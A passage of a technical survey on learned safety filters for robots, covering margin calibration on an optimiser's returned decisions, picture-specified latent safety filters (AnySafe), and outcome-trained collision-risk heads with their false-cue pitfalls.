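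### Calibrating on the plans a planner returns

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on safety margins themselves, in engineering problems instead of robotics. It gives an example with two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint is v ≤ 1, which ignores u much as agent B's cost ignores people. A margin of 0.9 tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1 and covers the error for 90% of random points. If the optimiser prefers high values of both numbers, it always returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true constraint.

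They found much the same in simulations of two chemical plants and a water network. A margin meant to cover 90% of random inputs covered 89% to 94% of them. Yet the optimiser's decisions broke the true constraint in 35% to 49% of cases, almost as often as with no margin. In another test on the chemical plants, the margin covered as few as 17% of the optimiser's decisions.

To correct this, they calibrate on those decisions. They set a margin, run the optimiser on 300 new problems and count how often the result breaks the true constraint. With a target of 12%, the margin passes if there are at most 19 violations. They rechecked 22 certified margins on fresh problems, and none had a violation rate above 5%.

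For a robot, this means running the whole planner, including the shield, in new scenes and counting the harmful outcomes. JEPA-Shield's 288 parking episodes are a test of this kind. They are better evidence than the theorem about the plans its planner returns, but only for similar car parks. A new planner or a different margin would need a new test.

People complicate this because they react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a loop in which the margin around a pedestrian affects the car's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian's behaviour, and that behaviour determines how large the margin should be. Its method starts with a large margin and alternates between collecting data and recalibrating.

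### A forbidden outcome as a picture

JEPA-Shield needs a definition of "unsafe" before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide later, by giving a latent safety filter a picture of the outcome to avoid. In the hardware test, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table, and the picture showed chocolates in the forbidden area.

The filter encodes the picture as a latent z_c and compares it with the current latent z:

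ℓ(z; z_c) = −cos(P(z), P(z_c))

P is a small network trained to make this cosine similarity high when objects are in similar positions. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is below a calibrated threshold. V, the function that looks ahead, takes z_c as an extra input. The researchers train V using random images from the world model's data as the picture, so one filter can handle many constraints.

In a simulated driving task, the filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94.2% across 50 pictures, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained for one fixed area. Without P, the accuracy fell to 75.5%, because similarity between raw latents was a poor measure of similarity in position. The robot arm experiment compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each for its own area. Given a picture of an area between two of those areas, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the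 fixed filters did.

A picture doesn't specify which of its contents are the problem. In AnySafe, the labels for P determine this, and they describe object positions. If the picture showed a child's hand under the brush, the filter might compare only the positions of the chocolates. AnySafe therefore still depends on a quantity someone chose in advance. It also needs many labels, and Agrawal and colleagues claim only that it can adapt to images the world model saw in training.

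Reducing a latent to the chosen quantity can also discard too much. When the whole driving filter ran on the output of P, the share of starting states from which the car stayed safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. P had kept the car's position but lost its heading.

### The case for learning from outcomes

Some hazards have no convenient quantity to decode. Nath and colleagues point out that even defining the physical state of a deformable object, such as a rope, is difficult. The spilled Skittles in the earlier filter experiment are a similar case. A cost head trained end to end on labelled outcomes can use any cue in the latent that predicts harm. It needs no list of measurements, whereas JEPA-Shield's decoders needed exact vehicle positions and maps of the unsafe area for training.

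It does need examples of harm, and people still have to recognise the harm to label it. Qu and colleagues obtained their examples by letting poorly trained drivers crash in simulation, and trained a head to predict the probability of a collision from the imagined latents. They warn that such a head can learn that braking causes collisions, because drivers in the data brake hard when in danger. A planner using that head would avoid braking when it should brake.

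To prevent this, they copy each recorded action sequence, add more braking to the copy, and penalise the head if it predicts a higher risk for the copy than for the original. This corrects a false cue only after someone has identified it. They also retrain the head on the planner's own driving, which supplies outcomes for the plans the search selects.

A robot can combine a learned cost with a check on decoded quantities. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a learned score ranks the plans, and a separate hard check determines which ones the robot may carry out. A wrongly low learned cost can't get a plan past the check, but if the check covers only collisions, the cost can still favour a plan that spills hot coffee.
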